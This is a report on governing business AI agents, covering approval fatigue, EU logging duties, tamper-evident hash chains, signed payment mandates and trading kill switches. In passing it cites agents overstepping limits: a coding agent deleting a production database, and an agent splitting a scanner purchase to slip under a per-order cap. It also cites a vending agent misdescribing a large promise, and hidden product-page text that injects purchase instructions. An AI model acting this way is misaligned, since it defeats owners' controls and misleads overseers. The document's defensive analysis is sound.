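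Yan also had one group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that decided every time. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the requests that went too far. An authority table that mostly requires approval could fail in the same way. The furniture maker's table is safer where an action is banned outright, as with bank details, because nobody can approve the request.

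Requests for approval often give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. Time pressure makes this worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure and trust in the agent affect how closely people check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while also doing their own work.

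The third cause is over-trust, or automation bias, which grows when a system has usually been right. Attackers can also exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda separate from IMDA's framework, cites Google DeepMind's work on anticipated attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

IMDA recommends that agents ask for approval less often and make each request easier to judge. Requests should be short and state the risk, and a reviewer may have to give written reasons before deciding on a high-risk action. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains complicated commands in plain language and lets users relax the settings on low-risk projects. Companies should also train reviewers, make sure they know the subject, and add automatic alerts.

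IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change a request, and how long they take, to see whether they still check. Koch and Wellbrock point out that a low rejection rate can mean either that the agent is good or that nobody is reading the requests. The furniture maker could find out which by occasionally planting a bad order, as Anthropic's vendor did with bad commands, and counting how many the head of purchasing catches. Koch and Wellbrock also warn against using employees as "liability buffers", who take the blame for an agent's errors without the time, evidence or authority to prevent them.

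### How far companies do this

There is little evidence on actual practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, before Singapore launched its framework. The researchers, most of them at universities, read public documents and wrote to the developers, but did not test the products. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others that act autonomously, and some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents at once but not individual ones. Twelve agents offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when users reached their limit. For 135 of the 240 safety entries in the Index, the developers had published no information. Some may have controls they do not describe, but a company choosing a purchasing agent could not confirm that from the public record.

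The Index covers products, and the surveys of companies contain little about controls. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and the figure measures interest in agents rather than how companies govern them. Koch and Wellbrock cite a finding by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that 68% of surveyed organisations cannot clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, but they give no sample size or sponsor. If the figure is roughly right, most of those organisations could not yet keep the kind of record IMDA describes, because they could not identify which actions were the agent's.

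Users sometimes turn off checks that become a nuisance. According to Anthropic's own usage data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its figures include individual developers as well as companies. None of these sources gives the number of companies that keep an agent register, write an authority table or rehearse stopping an agent.

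### Voluntary guidance and its limits

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the government's approach as practical and balanced, with guardrails that leave room for innovation. Guidance suits a field that changes quickly. IMDA revised its text within four months, which few legislatures could do, and it admits that methods for identifying agents still have gaps. A law passed in January might have fixed a technical standard that companies would soon have to abandon. Guidance also lets a company match its effort to the risk, so an agent that summarises meetings does not need the same controls as one that pays suppliers. Liability already gives solvent companies a reason to adopt the useful parts of the framework, and a large customer can require them by contract.

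The Index by Staufer and colleagues supports the case against a voluntary framework. It concludes from the missing safety information that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Its evidence concerns what developers disclose, so it doesn't prove that deployers neglect their internal controls, but a voluntary framework has no inspector to check whether they do. Careful firms also bear costs that careless competitors avoid, and a firm without the assets to pay a court judgment has little reason to bear them. Counterparties gain little from a register they can't see, whereas Delaware's draft law would require a public entry.

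Some parts of the framework would be easier to turn into law than others. A regulator could check at little cost that each agent has a named owner, a register entry and a working stop mechanism, and none of these depends on unsettled technology. The European Union already requires some logs by law. Approval gates would be harder to legislate, because a company could comply by appointing someone who approves everything.

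## Logging duties in the European Union and how a decision log works

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 legally requires several practices that Singapore only recommends, including logging, human oversight and registration. These duties apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer.

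### The duties and their dates

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, so if a cloud host holds the only copy, it might not be covered by either.

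Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must come to rest in a safe state, which is a stricter test than switching it off. For example, if someone stops a purchasing agent after it has cancelled a timber order but before it has placed the replacement, the factory has no timber on the way. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and to suspend the system if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

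Article 49 requires providers of most kinds of high-risk system to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. A provider must also register a system that does a listed job but that it has judged harmless enough to exempt. Among deployers, only public bodies have to register. A supplier who receives a strange order from a private company's agent could therefore learn from the database who made the system, but not who is using it.

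The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties on most high-risk systems. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. These articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement does not list the part of the Act that contains Article 49, so the registration duty formally applies already. But the rules defining a high-risk system were also postponed, so providers probably have little to register before December 2027.

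Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to further copies of the same type. A company could therefore release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and go on selling it without the required logs. Suppliers often replace the model inside an agent, and the amendment does not settle whether that is a significant change, so it is unclear how long the exemption would last. Agents can also change their behaviour in use, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace those changes.

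### Whether a purchasing or sales agent is high-risk

The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, policing and access to essential services, and the list is exhaustive. It does not include buying materials or selling goods, so the Act does not require logging for the furniture maker's purchasing agent in the Singapore example. The Act also would not require logging for the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Nannini and colleagues classify ordinary sales agents as subject to data protection law and transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI.

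A sales agent can still cross the line if it checks credit. Suppose that the furniture maker's sales agent receives two requests on the same day:

- A hotel company wants 40 tables and 60 days to pay. The agent reads the company's accounts and approves the credit. An agent built only for such checks is not high-risk, because it assesses a company.
- A private customer wants to pay for one table in instalments. The agent scores the customer's income and payment history. An agent built for this is high-risk, because it assesses whether a natural person should get consumer credit.

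The distinction comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If one agent does both jobs, the high-risk rules apply to it. They would still apply if an employee of the furniture maker approved each decision, because the Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use is on the list. They would also apply if the company gave the scoring to one agent and the decision to another, because the draft treats linked agents with a common high-risk purpose as one system. The rules are harder to apply to a self-employed carpenter, because the draft counts sole traders as natural persons but exempts a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data.

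The draft guidelines could classify more agents as high-risk than the list suggests. If a provider advertises an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion that could affect both providers and deployers of general-purpose agents. If the provider does rule out those uses, its duties may fall on a customer who ignores the exclusion. For example, if the furniture maker bought such an agent for office work and used it to score households, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026, and the guidelines would not bind courts.

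Even on the broad reading, the Act targets risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent could commit its deployer to millions in bad orders without creating any of these risks. Most deployers of purchasing and sales agents will therefore keep logs for their own reasons, or because a customer or insurer asks for them.

### What a useful entry contains

The Act does not list the data that most high-risk systems must record, as the appliedAI Institute notes in its guidance on record-keeping. A log is useful as evidence if someone who was not there can reconstruct a single action from it. For the furniture maker's order of screws, an entry could look like this:

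| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Monday, 09:14:07 UTC | Whether the agent acted before or after someone suspended it |
| Input | Stock report showing 300 screws against a minimum of 2,000, and the supplier's current price list | Whether wrong data or a hostile instruction led to the order |
| Tool call | Create a purchase order for 20,000 screws at $1,400 | Exactly what the agent requested |
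| Authority relied on | Login PUR-01, authority table version 3, orders up to $2,000 | Whether the company had authorised the order |
| Model version | Claude Sonnet 5, instructions version 7 | Whether a change of model or instructions came before the failure |
| Result | Order accepted, number 4471 | What happened, as opposed to what the agent requested |

Ordinary software logs are more likely to lack the authority field than any other. In a dispute about actual authority, a court needs to know what limit was in force when the agent placed the order, and the company may have changed it since. If a person approved the order, the entry should include their name and the text they saw.

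The log should also include refused requests. When the order system holds the fifth timber order, the entry shows that the limit worked, and a run of refusals can be a sign that the agent is trying to get around the limit. The order system, not the agent, has to write these entries, because an agent's own notes can be as unreliable as Claudius's.

### A hash chain in three entries

A company that keeps its own log can also rewrite it, but a hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. For a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on all entries up to that point.

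A toy rule computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the order's value in dollars, and keeping the last four digits. The chain starts from 5000.

| Entry | Order | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screws, $1,400 | 5000 × 7 + 1400 = 36,400 | 6400 |
| 2 | Timber, $1,900 | 6400 × 7 + 1900 = 46,700 | 6700 |
| 3 | Timber, $1,900 | 6700 × 7 + 1900 = 48,800 | 8800 |

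Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to $900 to hide some of the spending. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 6400 × 7 + 900 = 45,700, which gives 5700, but the log shows 6700. If the employee replaces 6700 with 5700, entry 3 no longer matches. The auditor gets 5700 × 7 + 1900 = 41,800, which gives 1800, but the log shows 8800.

The employee can fix that too by changing 8800 to 1800. The chain now runs 6400, 5700, 1800, and every calculation is correct. A computer can rebuild thousands of entries this way in moments, so a hash chain gives little protection against someone who controls the entire log.

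An outside copy of the last fingerprint solves this problem. If the company sent that fingerprint, 8800, to its auditor on Monday evening, the auditor can see that the rewritten chain ends in a different number. To avoid detection, the employee would need a false history that still ended in 8800, which is easy to construct with the toy rule, but nobody knows how to construct one with SHA-256. The auditor can also detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The auditor needs only the fingerprint, so the company can keep its prices and suppliers private. An outside copy doesn't reveal entries that were false from the start or actions that nobody logged.

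### Checking an action and signing a receipt

A hash chain shows whether someone has changed a record, but not whether the agent had permission to act. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a design called AgentBound that records both. Two of the three work at eBay. In AgentBound, a separate service examines each consequential action before it takes place, using three sets of rules:

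- The delegated authorization covers what the agent's credential allows, including any spending limit.
- The owner's "constitution" is a signed and numbered set of rules about when the agent should act, for example that a person must review every public announcement.
- The site's action contract describes what the action does on the receiving system, including whether anyone can reverse it.

Each set of rules produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. In the paper's example, an advertising agent wants to launch a campaign. Its credential permits this, but version 3 of the owner's constitution requires review, so the agent must wait for a person's approval. Approval can satisfy a review rule but cannot override a denial.

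The service then issues a receipt containing the action, the credential, the exact versions of the rules, the separate verdicts and the final decision. The agent signs the receipt with its private cryptographic key, and the service adds a second signature that covers the agent's. Anyone with the matching public keys can check that nobody has altered the receipt. An auditor can also retrieve those versions of the rules, rerun the decision and see whether the result is the same. Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies would also require signed records.

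For agents that run on a schedule, the owner grants a long-term permission that cannot be used directly. Before each run, the service issues a short-lived credential tied to the latest version of the constitution. If the owner tightens the rules on Tuesday, the new rules apply to Wednesday's run without anyone setting up the agent again.

Kaul and colleagues have not yet published evidence that AgentBound works. Their paper describes a benchmark but reports no results from it. The benchmark would measure how often the service's verdicts are correct, how many forbidden actions get through, whether receipts can be verified and how much delay the checks add. It would also compare the full design with versions that leave out one or two sets of rules.

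The design also depends on the agent having no other route to the systems it uses. At PocketOS, AgentBound would have stopped the deletion only if Railway had refused requests that lacked the service's clearance. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys or compromised the service, that the receipts go into a ledger nobody can rewrite, and that the owner has written good rules. A valid receipt can still be misleading if the agent misdescribes what it is doing. If it describes a $50,000 promise as a $1,000 sale, as Andon Labs' vending agent did in effect, the service may apply the correct rule to a false amount, and an auditor who repeats the decision will get the same wrong answer.

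### Withheld evidence and the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation to people who suffer harm. In some cases, they can claim compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective agent can claim against its manufacturer without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

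Claimants still have to prove a defect, which is difficult when the manufacturer has the records. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 of the Directive allows the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, but the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. The claimant must still prove the damage and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

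This rule applies more clearly to a company that hides a log than to one that never made a log, because the second company has nothing to disclose. A developer worried about lawsuits might decide that recording less is safer. The Directive partly closes this gap with another presumption, which covers products that break mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Its recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. Once Article 12 applies, this presumption could cover a high-risk agent without logs, but it could cover an ordinary purchasing agent only if another law required that agent to have logs.

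The Directive does not cover most of the losses that business agents cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A family whose photographs were deleted by an agent may have a claim under the Directive, but the car-rental businesses that lost their bookings through PocketOS would not, nor would a supplier left with a cancelled order. They would have to rely on contract or negligence law, where national rules decide what each side must disclose.

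Deployers are mostly outside the Directive as well, because it covers manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. A company that uses an agent becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and presume a breach of duty if they refused. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

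### How much logs can prove

Kaul and colleagues say their receipts turn governance from something people must trust into something they can verify. That is a fair description of the record of a decision, as long as their assumptions hold. Whether the receipts make the deployer answerable depends on what the record can be used to explain, who holds it and whether anyone may read it.

Logs are better evidence of what an agent did than of why. An AgentBound receipt also records why the service allowed an action, but not why the model proposed it. Some companies also store the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. That text can give investigators leads, but it may be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's confession. A court can often judge whether the deployer was careless without knowing the model's reasons. Those reasons matter more to engineers, who have to prevent a repeat,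 and to someone who suspects discrimination. A rejected credit applicant, for example, can learn from a log which data the agent received, but not how much weight the model gave each item.

The more serious problem is that the deployer usually holds the log and has the most to lose from it. It can delete entries, leave events out, or discard the log too soon. The AI Act's minimum is six months, whereas the Product Liability Directive gives a claimant three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A deployer could follow the six-month rule and still have no log left when a claim arrives. Some platforms keep even less. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited Agentverse, which had more than 36,000 registered agents, and found that it kept logs only for a limited recent period and offered no way to search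 them.

Defenders of logging answer that an auditor who holds a fingerprint of the log can detect tampering, and that the counterparty normally has its own copy of the order. The company can keep logs until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can also order companies it supervises to preserve data. Its authority mostly covers agents whose developer also made the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most other deployers. If courts or regulators treated missing logs as evidence against the deployer, deletion would be less attractive, at least to a company with assets to protect.

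Longer storage makes the privacy problem worse. A sales agent's log may contain customers' names, complaints and bank details, and reveal the working habits of the employees who approve its requests. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies and forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Logs also attract thieves, and a counterparty that sees the whole file may learn what its competitors pay.

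The company can reduce this conflict by storing customers' messages separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain, so that it can delete a message without breaking the chain. It should add a random number to each message before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the message. This makes it impractical to recover a short text, such as a name, by testing likely guesses against the fingerprint. The furniture maker could then keep the amount, time and authority for each order for years, and delete the emails after a few months. However, it may delete the one email that shows why the agent placed a disputed order, so it needs a procedure for preserving related messages as soon as someone complains.

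Someone also has to read the log, and that person's attention is likely to fade, as it does with approval fatigue. The company therefore needs automatic alerts for events such as repeated refusals or a sudden rise in spending. A business customer or supplier has no general right to see those alerts or the entries behind them before a dispute, but it can ask for access in the contract, along with a minimum storage period and a daily copy of the last fingerprint. A small supplier may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large buyer.

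## Payment mandates that identify an agent and cap its spending

A supplier that receives an order from a company's agent cannot see the buyer's agent register, authority table or logs. According to Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, the seller has to work out whether the software is a legitimate agent or a malicious bot, whether the buyer authorised the purchase, and whether the agent followed its instructions. Google, Visa and Mastercard have each designed a scheme that uses digital signatures to settle some of these questions. In Google's scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the buyer signs a mandate that states what the agent may buy, from whom and for how much.

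### How a digital signature works

Signing software creates two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer gives out. The software signs an order by combining the private key with the order's hash fingerprint. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the order.

Suppose the order's fingerprint is 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The seller checks the signature by raising 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the order's fingerprint. If someone had altered the order so that its fingerprint was 5, the check would fail. Anyone could work out a private key this small, but real keys are long enough to make that impractical.

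A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not who signed it. A bank, card network or other party the seller trusts therefore has to vouch that the key belongs to a particular company.

### One purchase, step by step

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the buyer is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text an agent reads contains instructions that change its behaviour. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore classes every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary software, not a language model, to do the checks.

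Suppose a dental clinic wants an agent to buy its supplies:

1. The clinic's manager describes the job, and the agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the permitted sellers and, if the clinic wishes, the goods. The payment mandate limits the amounts, payees and dates.
2. An approval screen, which must not run on a language model, shows both mandates to the manager. When the manager consents, for example with a face scan, the software signs them. They contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's private key.
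3. The agent fills a basket at a supplier, which sends back a signed checkout with the goods and the price. The agent offers to buy on those terms by signing two "closed" mandates. These contain the checkout's fingerprint and apply only to that order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the clinic's credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds its card details. The provider checks the signatures and limits, then issues a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only for this purchase.
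5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks that the fingerprint matches its current checkout and that the order meets the clinic's conditions. If it cannot tell, it can return an error and require the manager's approval.
6. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The supplier and the processor each sign a receipt.

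If a bank or other issuer has given the clinic its own signing credential, the signature in step 2 can be made with that. Otherwise the agent's provider signs with its own key, and the supplier has to trust the provider's claim that the manager agreed.

The supplier sees its own name on the approved list but doesn't need to see the others. The payment mandate goes to the payment firms, so the supplier doesn't see the clinic's budget. This protects the clinic's bargaining position, but the supplier has to rely on those firms to enforce the spending caps.

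If the clinic disputes the order, an investigator can collect the two mandates and the two receipts, recalculate the checkout's fingerprint, and check whether all four documents refer to the same purchase. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not specify how long anyone must keep these documents, how to retrieve them, or how to resolve disputes.

### A mandate for $2,000 an order and $10,000 a month

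The clinic's payment mandate allows its agent to spend up to $2,000 an order and $10,000 in total with five approved suppliers over 30 days. The total does not reset under AP2, so the clinic has to sign a new mandate each month. AP2 normally bars an agent from reusing a mandate after a successful purchase, so the clinic also has to add a recurrence condition that permits repeat orders.

| Day | Order | Does it pass? | Total spent |
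|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,800 of gloves from Supplier A | Yes | $1,800 |
| 4 | $2,400 of filling material from Supplier B | No, over $2,000 | $1,800 |
| 5 | $600 of masks from a supplier not on the list | No, wrong payee | $1,800 |
| 9 | Four orders of $1,900 for parts of one scanner from Supplier C | Yes, all four | $9,400 |
| 20 | $700 of gloves from Supplier A | No, the total would be $10,100 | $9,400 |
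| 21 | $500 of gloves from Supplier A | Yes | $9,900 |
| 32 | $80 of masks from Supplier D | No, the mandate has expired | $9,900 |

The scanner costs $7,600, nearly four times the limit for one order, but the agent buys it by splitting the purchase into four orders of $1,900. If the per-order limit were the only one, the agent could place 50 orders of that size and spend $95,000. The $10,000 limit on total spending prevents that, but it does not detect the split, and by day 20 the clinic can't buy all the gloves it needs.

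AP2 also lets a buyer limit how often the agent orders. At one order a week, the four scanner orders would take three weeks, giving the staff time to notice. But the agent would also have to wait a week to reorder gloves. A rule that adds up recent orders from the same supplier would suit the clinic better. Developers can write new conditions for AP2, but the checking software must reject any condition it doesn't recognise, so the clinic's payment firms would have to support the rule first.

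Enforcing the total cap requires a running total of all payments. The clinic should therefore restrict the mandate to one card, so that a single provider sees every payment. It should also test the limits, because the documentation is inconsistent about units. The per-order cap is defined in cents, so $2,000 is written as "200000", but one example gives a cap of "100.50". The documentation states no unit for the total cap.

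### Cancelling a mandate early

Suppose the manager discovers the scanner orders on day 10 and wants to stop the agent. AP2 has no message that tells sellers a buyer has revoked a mandate. Its designers recommend giving each mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and suggest that the agent's software include a way to manage active mandates. That feature may not help if the software is faulty or under an attacker's control.

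The clinic can more reliably stop payments through its credential provider, which can refuse to issue new tokens. AP2 also allows payment firms to invalidate tokens they have already issued. The checkout mandate still looks valid until day 30, so a supplier then learns of the revocation when the payment fails. The supplier should therefore wait for payment before starting any custom work. Because of apparent authority, the clinic should also write to all five suppliers. These steps don't recover money already spent on the scanner, but signing a $2,500 mandate each week would have limited the loss to one week's budget.

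### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol concentrates on identifying the agent. The agent signs each request it sends to a seller's website. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the seller must reconstruct the text that the agent signed and check the signature against it. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the seller, or a firm that runs its website, makes this check against Visa's registry of approved agents. Each signature works only once and for a limited time, so someone who intercepts a request cannot send it again. AP2 has no such registry and leaves sellers to decide which agents they trust.

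Mastercard Agent Pay also registers agents and gives them "agentic tokens", which are card credentials tied to a specific agent. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes a later addition, Verifiable Intent, which supplies proof, for use in disputes, of what the buyer authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google to be compatible with AP2. A seller could in principle use a card network's registry to identify an agent and a signed mandate to check its authority.

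### Know Your Agent

Payment firms call checks of this kind "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. There is no common standard yet. EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body, published a draft framework in September 2026 for recording what a buyer has authorised, and may cover Know Your Agent in later publications. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats Know Your Agent as part of governance, along with liability and referring decisions to people. A seller needs answers to five questions, and a payment scheme can provide only some of them.

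| Subject | The seller's question | What a payment scheme provides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and who is behind it? | A signature, and with Visa or Mastercard a registration |
| Capability | Can it do this job reliably? | Nothing in an AP2 mandate |
| Authority | What has the buyer allowed it to do? | The signed mandate |
| Provenance | Who built it, and which model does it run on? | No field for the model in an AP2 mandate |
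| Recourse | Who will put things right if it fails? | Evidence from the receipts, and the card network's rules on losses |

The law requires banks to check their customers, and regulators can fine banks that don't. Banks establish who owns a company, screen it against sanctions lists, and watch its account for signs of money laundering. Sellers have no comparable general duty to check agents. An agent can also change faster than the company behind it, because a supplier can replace the agent's model overnight. An agent check therefore has to cover each transaction as well as the initial registration.

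Checks on agents also depend on checks by banks, because a seller can trace a payment from the clinic's account to a business whose identity a bank has already verified.

### What a valid mandate does not prove

A valid mandate shows that an order fell within limits that the buyer, or someone vouching for the buyer, had signed, but not that the purchase was wise. The clinic's $1,800 order for gloves passes even if the clinic already has plenty of them.

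It also doesn't show whether someone misled the agent. A supplier's product page could contain hidden text telling agents that the clinic must replace its gloves at once for safety reasons. If the agent obeyed, every signature would still be genuine. AP2's designers accept that this can happen and rely on the mandate's limits to contain the damage, so the clinic could lose up to $10,000.

An agent can stay within its mandate and still make a purchase the buyer didn't foresee. *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $500 at travel merchants. It uses a valid account and stays within the limit, but books a flight the traveller never wanted. A mandate for one named flight would prevent the mistake, but it would also leave the agent little to decide.

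An agent that misunderstands the buyer can also write its mistake into the mandate, because the agent drafts the text the buyer signs. AP2 relies on the buyer to notice the error on the approval screen. A buyer who approves many mandates may stop reading them, as Anthropic's testers did with permission requests.

### Who bears the loss

If a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank that issued the card can reverse it through a chargeback. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide by a company that sells dispute services to merchants, explains that the seller usually bears the loss on a disputed online order unless it wins the dispute. If the order came through a card network's agent programme, with a verified agent and a token, the issuing bank typically bears the loss from fraud instead. If the buyer accepts that the agent placed the order but complains about the item or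 price, the seller bears the loss unless it can show that the order matched the mandate and its own listing. The card networks' rules do not make the agent's provider liable for chargebacks, although the provider's contracts may.

Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. If the agent's provider was registered with Visa, it would be hard for the clinic to claim that it never authorised the scanner. However, Chargeflow says that Visa has set no separate procedure for agent disputes and does not explain how a bank should weigh the rule in a particular case. The clinic could still complain under the ordinary rules if the scanner arrived broken.

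American Express promises to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake, but its announcement does not explain whether sellers bear any of the cost. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes how losses are split between seller, bank and agent platform as largely unresolved, except in straightforward fraud. Worldpay processes payments for merchants and sells tools for detecting agents, so it has an interest in stressing the risk, but Chargeflow's reading of the rules supports that description.

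### Early use and the gatekeeper objection

These schemes are still in early use. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but 37% would let it authorise payments. Visa reported live agent purchases in Europe in July 2026, and TinyFish puts participation at more than 30 card-issuing banks but only four merchants. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to some US subscribers in November, requires the user to approve every purchase, so it is not yet a test of spending under a standing mandate. These figures measure willingness and participation, not the number of purchases, and give little indication of how many companies let agents pay suppliers.

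If the schemes spread, the firms that run them could become gatekeepers. An agent that Visa has not approved would fail the check at every seller that relies on Visa's registry, and Visa can disqualify an agent provider from its programme. The card networks also have a strong position in setting the standards. Six of them own EMVCo, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, and members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO Alliance group developing specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Cloud companies could gain similar power over agents' identities. Dey and Viradecha describe the identity systems of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as proprietary, and treat whether an agent registered on one platform can prove its identity on another as an open problem.

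Defenders of the schemes can answer that their technical standards are open, since anyone can build software for AP2 and Visa based its protocol on a public standard for signing web messages. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports a joint effort to make the companies' systems work together. This would make it cheaper for sellers to support several schemes, but each network would still decide which agents to approve. AP2's signing credentials go further than a shared message format, because they let a seller that trusts the buyer's bank accept a mandate without any relationship with the agent's provider.

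Central approval also has a benefit, since removing a dangerous agent from a registry protects every seller that checks the registry. But a developer removed by mistake may have to rely on its contract with the network or on competition law, whereas a government that suspends a business normally has to give reasons and allow an appeal. A public registration number, such as the one in Delaware's draft law, could let sellers identify the company behind an agent without a card network's approval.

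## Order limits and kill switches in algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, software decides when to buy or sell, at what price or in what quantity, usually without a person approving each order. A faulty program can commit its firm to billions of dollars of trades within an hour, so the United States, the European Union and India all have binding rules for limiting and stopping these programs. Many trading programs follow fixed rules and are not AI agents, but like AI agents they act in a firm's name faster than its staff can keep up.

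### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its system SMARS split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The fullest account of the system's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

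SMARS still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

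On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending child orders after filling the customers' orders. While SMARS was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run Power Peg too.

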